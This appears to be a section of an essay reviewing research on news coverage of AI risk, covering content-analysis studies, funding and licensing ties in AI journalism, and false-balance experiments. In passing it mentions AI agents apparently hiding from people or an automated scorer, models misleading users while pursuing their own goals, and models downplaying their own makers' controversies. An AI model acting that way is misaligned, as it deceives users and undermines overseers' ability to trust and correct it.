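In July 2025 the same three researchers published a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covering 12,385 articles about AI's negative effects from six countries over the same period. This time they used seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks listed in existing academic, government and industry frameworks. The model did far better on these categories, with an average F1 of 0.90 on 300 hand-coded statements.

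The category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20.1% of the American articles, nearly three times the share for existential risk in the first study. The two results don't conflict, because the category includes AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, but also AI that makes mistakes, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the possible rights of AI systems.

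Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets covered different subjects within the "AI safety" category. Articles in left-leaning outlets were mostly about unreliable systems, such as a ChatGPT that has no real moral compass and whose guardrails users can easily break. Those in right-leaning outlets centred on AI that might wipe out humanity or escape its control. A chart of "AI safety" coverage by political leaning would not distinguish these subjects. The researchers give examples but don't count how many articles fell on each side, so the size of the difference is unknown.

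The figures for discrimination show the same problem even more clearly. Right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination and toxicity in 36.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 24.9%, but they covered different kinds of cases. The right-leaning articles complained about image generators that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour and chatbots that favoured left-wing sources. The left-leaning articles described mortgage software that discriminated against non-white applicants and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

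The right-leaning group was also small, with about 460 American articles, more than half of them from two sites, Hot Air and NewsBusters. The finding about extinction on the American right therefore depends heavily on a few sites that mainly comment on the news, and it may be a poor guide to reporting in larger conservative papers.

### Warnings after ChatGPT

Worries about losing control of AI appeared in newspapers long before chatbots. Anthis and colleagues cite a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times, which found that this concern was growing, and also found hopes for AI in health care.

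Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They describe a tenfold rise in attention in their abstract, but their monthly average rose about sixfold, from 132 articles before the release to 842 after.

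The study used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. For example, "artists are warning against AI images" gets the label "warning", with the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. After the launch, the warning label's share of all labels tripled. Labels related to any kind of danger rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of the total, and the proportion of articles containing at least one of them rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

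The researchers then read 400 sentences that the software had labelled as being about danger, half from before the launch and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences (35% by one coder's count and 31% by the other's) and about two thirds of the later ones (64% and 67.5%). Much of the increase came from specific worries, such as email fraud and students cheating with chatbots. The share describing vague threats from AI in general also roughly doubled, to nearly a third. Because the sample included only sentences labelled as being about danger, these figures don't mean that two thirds of AI coverage was alarming.

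Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that the narrative became much more alarmist, but their figures allow a milder reading. The sample runs to the end of May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, so it includes the open letter calling for a pause in AI development and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. People were issuing more warnings, and a newspaper that reports them will use the word "warn" more often without exaggerating.

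The mix of outlets also changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles and 3.5% of those from MSN dated from before the launch, and the five Indian sites had published very little by then. Some of the difference between the two periods may therefore come from differences between news organisations. Comparing each site with its own earlier coverage would have dealt with this, though several sites had published too little about AI before the launch for a useful comparison.

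### Hype, disappointment and drama

The opposite complaint is that journalists promote AI. Nielsen's article on AI hype relies mainly on Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' review of 30 studies, which found that most research reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The New York Times dominates the data in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies, according to Ryazanov and colleagues, so this finding partly reflects one newspaper's coverage. Three recent studies dispute the idea that coverage is mostly hype.

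Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits dominated 46% of the articles in their three dailies in the year to June 2022, while costs dominated 37%. Most of the difference came from the Wall Street Journal, where benefits dominated 58% of articles. Costs dominated half of the articles in the Washington Post. But the researchers distinguish favourable coverage from hype, which they define as extravagant promises combined with rising media attention. They found few such promises, usually confined to a sentence or two connected with someone who had a stake in the product. Articles that described AI as a disappointment were more common.

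Over half of the 208 articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and nine in ten dealt mainly with the present. Only five mentioned mass unemployment, and few mentioned a threat to humanity. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, usually when someone was criticising them.

This reporting was sober, and much of it was fair about the products of the day, but it was a poor guide to what came next. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the sample ended, and readers who had learned from these papers to lower their expectations for AI would have been badly surprised by the following four years. Reporters can avoid hype and still give readers the wrong idea of where a technology is heading. Counting optimistic and pessimistic sentences can't reveal that error, because the count is the same whether the sober view turns out right or wrong.

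João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared the New York Times with the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that journalists were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT but often stressed tension and uncertainty. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change, and all three treated AI's arrival as inevitable, but not its consequences. Magalhães, who doesn't regard this as an improvement on hype, argues that treating AI as inevitable served the interests of big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

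Magalhães and Smit interpret the language of three newspapers and don't count how many articles took inevitability for granted. But if they are right, the bias matters a lot for alignment, because one possible response to an unsolved safety problem is to postpone building the systems that have it. An article can leave out that option and still describe the danger so bleakly that coders would record its tone as very negative.

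The third study concerns language that makes AI sound human, which critics of hype often object to because it makes a product seem cleverer than it is. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) examined 18,032 English-language articles published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Large language models were the main subject of 1,631 articles, about 9%. Of these, 45.5% described the models as doing things, but only 8.8% (about 140 articles, or 0.8% of the whole collection) described them as having thoughts or other mental abilities. The researchers found none that credited the models with feelings.

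How often news stories described AI in mind-like terms varied between outlets but not significantly between regions. Some reporters used these terms because they were repeating company language, some as convenient shorthand, and some to attack the technology, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters". A count of human-like verbs would not distinguish between these uses.

The dispute over alignment is partly about whether a model can be said to scheme or want something. Coding such words as hype in a content study therefore means assuming that one side is right.

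### Whether the gloom is about AI

North American news about AI is gloomier than news about AI elsewhere. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, examined whether this difference has anything to do with AI. They compared 8,924 AI articles, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, with 4,000 articles from the same outlets that were not mainly about AI. The other studies lack such a comparison group.

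Two language models identified the moral of each article, meaning the lesson a reader would take from it. North American articles leaned towards morals about risk, greed, bias and scepticism, while those from other regions leaned more towards progress and cooperation. The models also rated each article as negative, neutral or positive, and the shares rated negative change how the regional difference in morals should be interpreted.

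| Share of articles rated negative | About AI | Not mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American outlets were more negative in general, but less negative about AI than about other subjects. A reader who finds American AI coverage bleak may be noticing the tone of American news as a whole. This fits the preference for bad news that Galtung and Ruge described in the 1960s, and it makes it harder to argue that newspapers single out AI for negative coverage.

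Piper and Pearman also measured how much of the cautionary tone general negativity explains. North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral before they adjusted for negativity, and 5.0 points more likely afterwards. But the two features tend to occur together, because an article that teaches caution will usually also read as negative. Adjusting for negativity may therefore remove some of the difference they wanted to measure. The comparison in the table doesn't have this problem and is more convincing.

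Human judges rated 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's as at least moderately relevant. But the two models' ranked keyword lists had only low to moderate overlap, so the results depend considerably on which model is used.

The comparison still leaves out the size of the risks. Coverage that is less negative than average is too positive if AI is more dangerous than the average news subject, while even the 33.1% is too negative if the dangers are mostly imaginary.

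### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Most of this research describes a period that ended in 2024.

| Study | Outlets | Period | Who classified the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 3 American dailies | July 2021 – June 2022 | people |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news sites | May 2022 – May 2023 | software, then people for 400 sentences |
| Piper and Pearman | 12 outlets in four regions | January 2022 – September 2024 | two language models |
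| Allaham and colleagues, first study | 157 outlets in 27 countries | January 2022 – October 2024 | a language model |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | 15 outlets in four regions | 2022–2024 | software, then people |

*Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a Virginia Tech thesis on established American news organisations, lists existential risk among the main fears of that year, alongside disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms and environmental costs. It identifies themes but does not measure how much space each one got.

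Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, examined whether news about AI risks affects stock returns, starting with all 387,051 articles that the Wall Street Journal published from 2016 to 2025. An article counted as AI-risk news if it contained at least one term from a list about AI and one from a list about risk. The proportion of such articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022.

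That is a 25-fold rise, which is too big to be an accident of the method. The level is less informative, since the two terms can appear in unrelated paragraphs of the same article. Nguyen and Wischnewski looked for articles about AI in general and found that they made up only 0.9% of the New York Times's output in 2022–2024. The two counts cover different newspapers and years, and they also use different rules for which articles to include.

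Shen then used software to group articles by their vocabulary and matched the resulting themes to the seven MIT categories that Allaham's team had used. Themes matched four categories: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. None matched AI system safety, the category that includes misalignment.

The Journal did not necessarily ignore alignment for ten years, because some of its coverage may have been classified under misinformation. The peaks in that category came mostly from news about the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and state laws, and companies' voluntary safety commitments, so it included articles about how to govern dangerous AI systems. Finding out whether it also included coverage of alignment would mean reading the articles.

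None of these samples includes anything from 2026, so they miss the Hugging Face break-in and the weeks in September when a 10% chance of extinction led the evening news. The 2.8% from the first Allaham study is also an average over nearly three years, so a short burst of extinction stories would barely show in it. The figure is good evidence that extinction did not dominate AI news up to October 2024, but it doesn't show how the press covers AI now.

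### What the counts leave out

None of these researchers checked whether the claims in an article were true. When Hubinger's estimate was reported around the world, some reporters got it right and others attributed it to Coxon. Both kinds of report would fall under AI system safety in the MIT categories, and both would probably count as negative. A risk category also cannot show whether a story said the Hugging Face agents were hiding from people or from an automated scorer.

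These studies also didn't measure how articles weighed disagreements about alignment. A story quoting one researcher who calls alignment unsolved and another who expects current methods to work would count as a mention of the risk, just like a story quoting only one of them. The categories also wouldn't distinguish sceptics who doubt the danger itself from those who doubt its timing or the need for new laws. The studies therefore can't be used to confirm or refute claims of false balance, whichever side the coverage is said to favour.

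Surveys of AI researchers don't supply the missing reference point for these percentages. In a 2024 University College London survey, 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. That is close to the 2.8% of articles, but the match is a coincidence. Each researcher could name only one worry, whereas an article can mention five risks, and counting only articles about harm would raise the articles' share to more than twice the researchers'. A share of articles also isn't a probability, so it can't be too high or too low compared with a 5% chance of extinction.

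The July 2025 study compares newspapers with an outside standard, the documents behind the MIT repository. Misuse by malicious people is the second most common category in the news and the third most common in the documents, 71% of which mention it. Misinformation ranks last in the documents, 46% of which mention it, but ranks higher in the news. This shows that journalists and people who write risk frameworks have different interests. It doesn't show which group has its priorities right, because the number of frameworks that list a danger is weak evidence of how likely or how bad it is.

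People will have to read the articles to answer the remaining questions, because a language model that has trouble telling harm from no harm is unlikely to notice that a reporter has dropped the word "if". At 20 minutes each, one person could read all 1,180 or so articles that mention existential risk in the first Allaham study in about ten working weeks. That reader could also check each factual claim against its source.

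## Money, careers and access in AI journalism

Reading those 1,180 articles could reveal which claims were wrong, but not why reporters got them wrong. Critics usually blame money. AI companies pay publishers, foundations concerned with extinction risk pay reporters, and every newsroom needs readers. Most of these arrangements are public. They create a conflict of interest, but they don't prove that the money changed any stories, and few critics try to show that it did.

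### Clicks and subscriptions

A website that sells advertising earns more when more people open a story. It therefore has a reason to run frightening headlines, since the Upworthy experiments found that negative words draw slightly more clicks, and to avoid slow investigations that few people read. *The case for journalism on AI* argues that advertising discourages such investigations. It appeared on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI. Its author had just joined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that pays for reporting on AI, and was writing in a personal capacity.

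Subscriptions should push coverage towards whatever existing readers will keep paying for. Vicsek and colleagues' study of three American dailies is consistent with this. Articles in the Wall Street Journal, whose investor readers presumably want to hear about opportunities, dwelt mostly on AI's benefits, while those in the Washington Post were gloomier. But the Journal may also cover more product launches, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Subscribers will also read warnings. According to the same forum post, an essay by Ian Hogarth on the race to "god-like AI" was among the Financial Times's most-read articles of its year.

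AI also threatens publishers' income. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that visits to news sites fell after Google introduced AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, in May 2024 and changed its ranking system that August. Publishers are therefore covering a technology that has hurt their business, which might make their coverage harsher. Losing income also makes it harder for newsrooms to turn down outside money.

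### A thin press corps

The forum post cites an estimate by Shakeel Hashim that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. This is a rough guess from before 28 February 2025, so it is nearly two years old. Hashim also has a conflict of interest, because he edits Tarbell's publication, Transformer, and Tarbell raises money on the premise that there are too few AI reporters. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was less worried. In a November 2025 review on Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, he said that there was more tech reporting every day and that he never had trouble finding material.

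A shortage of specialist reporters is likely to push coverage towards sources that make reporters' work easier, usually companies with press offices but sometimes safety groups with finished reports. The evidence for this is indirect. Journalists told Reuters Institute researchers that they go back to people who answer quickly when they are short of time, and generalists covered the MMR scare less well than medical correspondents did.

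Reporters who specialise in AI have better careers if it turns out to matter enormously. This gives them an incentive to favour hopeful or terrifying stories over ones that present AI as a moderately useful office product. The bias is plausible but hard to measure, because these specialists have so far been right that the subject was important.

### Access

AI companies decide who interviews their executives and who tries a model before the public does. A reporter who hopes for another interview has a reason to avoid hard questions. Such leniency would be difficult to detect, because it would mostly consist of questions that were never asked. Researchers could look for it by comparing launch coverage from reporters who tested a new model in advance with coverage from those who got it on launch day.

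In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that had criticised it. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI's pressure did change the article, but NBC should have given readers that disclosure anyway.

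People who leave AI companies control access too. Jacob Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview in September 2026, and a newspaper that hopes to interview the next person to resign has a reason to treat him kindly. This incentive pushes coverage towards alarm, and may be part of why some outlets called him a whistleblower when he had revealed nothing confidential.

### Deals and lawsuits

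Since 2023 AI companies have also been paying news publishers to license articles, which they use to train their models and answer users' questions. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists the reported terms. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, The Times of London and the New York Post, agreed a deal with OpenAI worth more than $250 million over five years. The magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith gets at least $16 million a year. Le Monde gives its journalists a quarter of its licensing revenue, so reporters there who write about OpenAI may be profiting from it personally. These contracts are confidential, as Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* points out, so readers seldom learn the full terms.

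OpenAI also gives money to journalism, including a gift to a fund for non-profit local newsrooms, covered in Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). According to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026), in September 2026 the company promised another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute for Journalism. The programme helps newspapers such as the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Seattle Times use AI.

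The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis has called OpenAI's payments to publishers "pure lobbying" and, in effect, hush money. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with Axios in latest media deal* makes clear that he meant the payments would prevent more copyright lawsuits. Such payments should also make publishers gentler with the companies that pay them, but his remark doesn't establish whether they prevent unflattering stories.

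Individual cases don't settle whether deals with AI companies affect coverage. The Wall Street Journal, whose owner has the largest known OpenAI deal, broke Coxon's story, in which he said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was behaving responsibly. This is limited evidence of independence, because he was resigning from Anthropic and the story mostly damaged that company. Axios, which also has a deal with OpenAI, ran the November scoop that embarrassed Amodei and showed Altman speaking up for human control. That could be seen as a favour to a partner, but an outlet with no deal would have wanted the scoop just as much, and Axios had also published Coxon's criticisms of OpenAI.

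Other publishers have sued AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Everything PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker on a public relations trade site, still listed it as a litigant in November 2026. Publishers mostly sign deals or sue, as the Reuters Institute puts it, and occasionally do both. Dow Jones, the News Corp subsidiary that publishes the Wall Street Journal, has sued the AI search company Perplexity, while OpenAI pays News Corp.

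A publisher that is suing an AI company has a reason to dwell on the company's faults. If this affected the Times, it didn't do so in an obvious way. Barakat's sample began days after the paper filed its suit, and she found that two thirds of the people it quoted worked in commercial technology. (Her count covers who was quoted, so the articles could still have been hostile.)

The effect a lawsuit should have on coverage of existential risk is even less clear. The publishers' case is easier to make if a chatbot is a machine for reproducing other people's articles, a view that is hard to reconcile with warnings about systems that could outwit their makers. A newspaper that is suing might therefore be tough on AI companies and still tend to play down the risk of losing control of AI.

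### The Tarbell Center

The angriest argument about money in AI journalism is over grants to the Tarbell Center. Manifund's database lists about $26.0 million in grants to the center since 2022, roughly a tenth of what News Corp is due from OpenAI.

Tarbell's main programme is a year-long fellowship (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, *Fellowship*). Fellows train for three months and then work as reporters in a newsroom for nine. Tarbell pays salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Past hosts include Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. Tarbell also funds individual stories and publishes Transformer. In October 2026 it announced that it would give at least $10 million to newsrooms and series by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first grants were $250,000 to an investigative team at the American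 broadcaster NPR and $480,000 to "Machine Gods", a new show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose.

Manifund traces 89% of Tarbell's money to Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up the foundation to give away their fortune. Another 8% came from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded AI safety work. The Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI complained about, gave $150,000, less than 1%. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists family foundations with no evident interest in AI risk, but their share must be tiny. Moskovitz signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic.

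Tarbell's stated safeguards cover what gets written. Its director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor that it never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". Newsrooms keep all editorial decisions under the new grants programme. Transformer's editors name Coefficient Giving as their main funder in *Editorial standards and ethics* and say that they remain independent of it. They also acknowledge some core views, but want open debate beyond those. People at several host newsrooms told Semafor that the fellows answer to the newsroom's editors.

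Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, thinks such a firewall is in the wrong place, because Tarbell uses its influence earlier, when it chooses the fellows. This is the critics' best argument, and Crosson's reply doesn't answer it. Tarbell told the Washington Examiner, for *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, that it judges applicants on journalism and knowledge of AI, not ideology. Newsrooms also interview the candidates before accepting them. But a fellowship that advertises on the effective altruism forum is unlikely to attract a cross-section of opinion. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* tells readers there that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". The earlier forum post is more careful, and warns that journalism is a poor choice for people who only want to broadcast conclusions.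 Even so, its author listed treating talk of human-level AI as marketing hype among the press's failings, then partly withdrew this when a commenter objected.

Fellows also have a career incentive to please Tarbell. They can extend their placements for a second year, and those with the best records can become senior fellows. Ambitious fellows who can guess what kind of story Tarbell would admire may pursue it without being asked.

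The Washington Examiner looked for evidence of slant in the articles published by Tarbell's 2025 fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics, and that fellows who wrote positive stories often wrote negative ones too. The negative subjects it listed include chatbots that encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and data centres' energy use. Only one, models that mislead users while pursuing their own goals, resembles the danger Tarbell's funders are best known for worrying about. Most of the others are present harms that critics of extinction coverage say the press neglects.

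The review had no comparison group either, so it cannot show whether other reporters covered AI more positively. They may not have, since Allaham's team found that about half of the news articles reporting any effect of AI reported a negative one. The Examiner itself mentions that negative headlines attract readers, which could produce the same pattern even without a donor.

The critics have a better argument about scale. Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. If Hashim's estimate was roughly right, one donor's money was about to support a group almost as large as the world's existing full-time AI press. NBC News cut jobs in October 2025, only a month after taking on a reporter paid by Tarbell. Max Tani, who reported the NBC story for Semafor, thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but that editors should think twice about reporters whose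 salaries come from a group with a point of view. Semafor had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing anything. An expert on media ethics in non-profits declined to comment to Tani because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that the public hears from organisations that warn of extinction without being told who funds them. In Techdirt, she gave the example of the film *The AI Doc* and the Future of Life Institute's $500,000 grant to Tristan Harris's group. *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, an episode of the AI Inside podcast on which she was the guest, puts the funding for such groups in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

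Weiss-Blatt is right that readers should know about funding ties, but her rule has to apply to everyone. The New York Post reported that AI "doomers" had been spending a fortune, and that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls this deceptive. By the Post's own account, only $611 million, about a tenth, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. Weiss-Blatt's rule would also require the Post to mention that OpenAI pays its owner.

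Foundations have different aims in funding AI journalism. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds reporting, gives its AI fellows up to $25,000 each to investigate surveillance, government algorithms and data centres. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, its staff accuse the technology industry of "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting extinction narratives. The Center's fellows must plan how their findings will reach people who can act on them, a requirement closer to advocacy than anything in Tarbell's published rules.

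### What the people quoted stand to gain

Sources have incentives too, and even a reporter with no outside money has to quote them. Journalists seek out researchers with alarming results, and also those who say the alarm is nonsense. Executives may gain from talk of their products' power, as the criti-hype argument holds, but they may also gain from calming regulators. Commentators on each side have something to sell. Yudkowsky has a book about extinction, and Weiss-Blatt writes a newsletter called AI Panic.

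DeepLearning.AI, a company that sells AI courses, published the letter *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*. Its writer respects people who sincerely fear extinction, while thinking them badly wrong, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI. But those organisations' interests don't always favour the most extreme claim. A Philadelphia Inquirer article (2026) on safety groups that back online videos quotes a Future of Life Institute spokesman who was pleased to have Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders on the same side. Many of these new allies don't share the movement's worst fears, so a campaigner who wants to keep them has a reason to talk about corporate accountability before extinction.

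Strong claims are also an unreliable way to get attention, and until about 2026 resigning in the hope of becoming famous was unlikely to work. Fortune compared Coxon's resignation with earlier ones and argued that the public mood explained much of the difference in attention. Geoffrey Hinton left Google and gave his warning in May 2023, before there was a public backlash against AI. Two senior safety researchers left OpenAI a year later, when much of the public still saw Altman's firing and return as an internal company matter.

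### How to look for an effect

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether OpenAI's deals soften coverage of OpenAI. Comparing a newspaper's articles before and after it signed won't do, because AI news was changing everywhere, as the jump that Ryazanov and colleagues measured after ChatGPT shows. The researcher has to subtract the change at papers that did not sign, a method known as difference-in-differences. These figures are invented:

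| Share of OpenAI articles that are critical | Before the deals | After the deals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that signed | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Papers that did not | 42% | 55% | +13 points |

The estimated effect of the deals is 6 − 13, or −7 points. Papers became more critical after signing, but the second row shows that they would probably have become even more critical without the deals, which a before-and-after comparison would miss.

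This comparison works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the deals, which is a strong assumption. In Ryazanov's data, coverage at BuzzFeed roughly tripled after ChatGPT, while coverage at the Indian sites grew about tenfold. Publishers who sign may already like AI companies better than those who sue, and negotiations start months before the announcement. A researcher could check whether coverage in the two groups changed similarly for a year or two before the first deal. It would also help to compare coverage of OpenAI with coverage of Anthropic or Google within the same outlet. If an outlet becomes gentler with every AI company, the cause is probably a change of editor or mood, but if it becomes gentler only with the company paying it, the deal is a more likely cause.

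The deals are suitable for this because publishers signed them at different times. Renewals may be even better, because a publisher with a five-year contract risks little by annoying OpenAI in the second year and more in the fifth, which for News Corp runs from 2028 to 2029.

Nobody seems to have published such a study yet. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* applies a similar method to publishers that block AI companies' web crawlers, but it examines visits and output. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), by two companies that sell publicity tools, counted 91 deals and found that pages from OpenAI's partners got 48% more citations in ChatGPT. That finding is about the chatbot's behaviour, not the newspapers', and the deals may not explain it, since large publishers are more likely to get deals and ChatGPT might cite them anyway.

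Payments from AI companies could plausibly affect how newspapers cover them. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites several studies, on subjects other than AI, that linked an outlet's advertisers to its reporting. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) comes closest to the design needed to test this, though it studied AI models instead of newspapers. Following a plan published in advance, researchers collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them. Some companies' models played down their own maker's controversies. A researcher could use the same stories to study newspapers, recording which papers ran each one, how prominently, and whether the company at fault was paying them.

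The natural comparison for Tarbell's fellows is with applicants who nearly won a fellowship. Tarbell interviews candidates before the newsrooms do, so it must know which applicants it rated almost as highly as the fellows. If those people also work as reporters, a researcher could compare their articles on AI with the fellows', before and after the fellowship began. Tarbell would have to share the names, and it has as much reason as its critics to want to know whether the fellowship changes coverage.

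## What coverage does to readers

A slanted article does little harm if nobody believes it. Experiments can test whether people do by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and comparing what they believe afterwards. Counting articles can't show this, because readers skip stories, forget them and distrust some newspapers. Most experiments on false balance have been about vaccines or climate change. The main experiments on AI instead tested the complaint that extinction stories distract people from present harms.

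### Hearing from both sides

Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news items. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only the claims against, one gave only the claims for, and one covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. Their analysis suggests that readers became less certain because they thought experts were divided, though the researchers could randomly assign only the articles, not the beliefs. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) reports a companion experiment with 320 undergraduates, in which readers of the balanced article were also less inclined to have their future children vaccinated.

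Those readers had little else to go on, so they reasonably inferred that experts disagreed. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, instead showed participants exactly how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review. Critics mostly liked five of the films and were lukewarm or divided about the rest. Participants then estimated each film's overall score out of 100 on a review website. Some had also read a line from the film's best review and one from its worst, and knew that Koehler had chosen the lines that way.

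The two quotations made people slightly worse at telling good films from mediocre ones. In the first version of the experiment, people who saw the quotations put the good films 34.3 points above the mediocre ones on average, compared with 35.4 points for people who saw only the numbers. In the third version, where participants rated each quoted line before giving their estimate, the gap was 30.5 points with the quotations and 35.1 without them.

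Koehler reports the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. It was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 in the three versions. At 0.29, a random person from the quotation group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, and at 0.59 about 66%. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Koehler suspects the effect is larger in real news, where a quotation gets more attention than a background statistic.

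His second study, on economics, showed each of 393 people one statement and the percentage of a panel of leading economists who agreed with it. On whether a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, 93% of the panel agreed and 2% disagreed. On whether a higher federal minimum wage would noticeably hurt the job prospects of people with few skills, the panel split 38% to 36%. Adding one comment from each side lowered perceived agreement on issues where economists nearly all agreed, and hardly changed it on divisive ones. It also made people less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the near-consensus issues to guide government policy. The effect on perceived agreement was again modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers not explained by the study's other factors.

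The findings are mixed. Koehler cites an experiment in which a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. In another, a pair of conflicting articles made readers less certain about one controversy but more certain about a second.

### How much a statement of the evidence repairs

Koehler's experiments were a severe test of weight-of-evidence reporting, which quotes both sides but tells readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. His participants had more exact information about expert opinion than any newspaper provides, and two quotations still shifted their answers. This may be because people find it hard to discount a vivid example even when they know why it was chosen. In an older experiment he describes, people who saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard thought worse of prison guards in general, even though they knew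 this guard was unusually cruel.

Imundo and Rapp (2021) got a more encouraging result from three experiments on climate change. Reading contrarian claims lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when a climate scientist's view appeared alongside, and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. But estimates did not fall among people who then read a statement about the broader consensus, and some of their beliefs ended up closer to the science than those of people who had read no contrarian claims. In Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), the researchers recommend such statements as a way to include fringe views in a story without making settled questions look open.

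The two results can be reconciled. Koehler compared people who had only the numbers with people who also had the quotations, so the quotations could only mislead. In the climate experiments, the statement probably told many people something new. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that the public thinks 57–67% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, when the true figure is about 97%. Correcting such a large mistake can easily outweigh the harm from quoting one contrarian.

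In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested three other remedies available to television. Their 887 participants, nearly all German students, read about an invented disease, then watched a mock debate in which someone attacked the vaccine against it. In every experiment, the debate left participants less keen on the vaccine.

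| Remedy | What it repaired |
|---|---|
| Exact counts of expert opinion (Koehler) | not everything; two opposing quotations still blurred the consensus |
| A statement of the consensus after the contrarian's claims (Imundo and Rapp) | all of the loss, with some gain |
| Five defenders of the vaccine against one critic, instead of three against three (Schmid and colleagues) | no reliable benefit |
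| An explanation of false balance before the debate (Schmid and colleagues) | a small part, on most measures |
| A defender who answered the critic's claims (Schmid and colleagues) | more than the warning did, but not all |

The failure of the five-to-one panel is surprising, because a lopsided panel is the most literal way to give views their due weight. It made no clear difference even when all six guests spoke, and about four in five viewers could recall the exact numbers. On every measure in the two larger experiments, the rebuttal accounted for at least twice as much of the difference in people's views as the warning did. A producer worried about misleading the audience would therefore do better to book one guest who can answer the claim than several who disagree with it.

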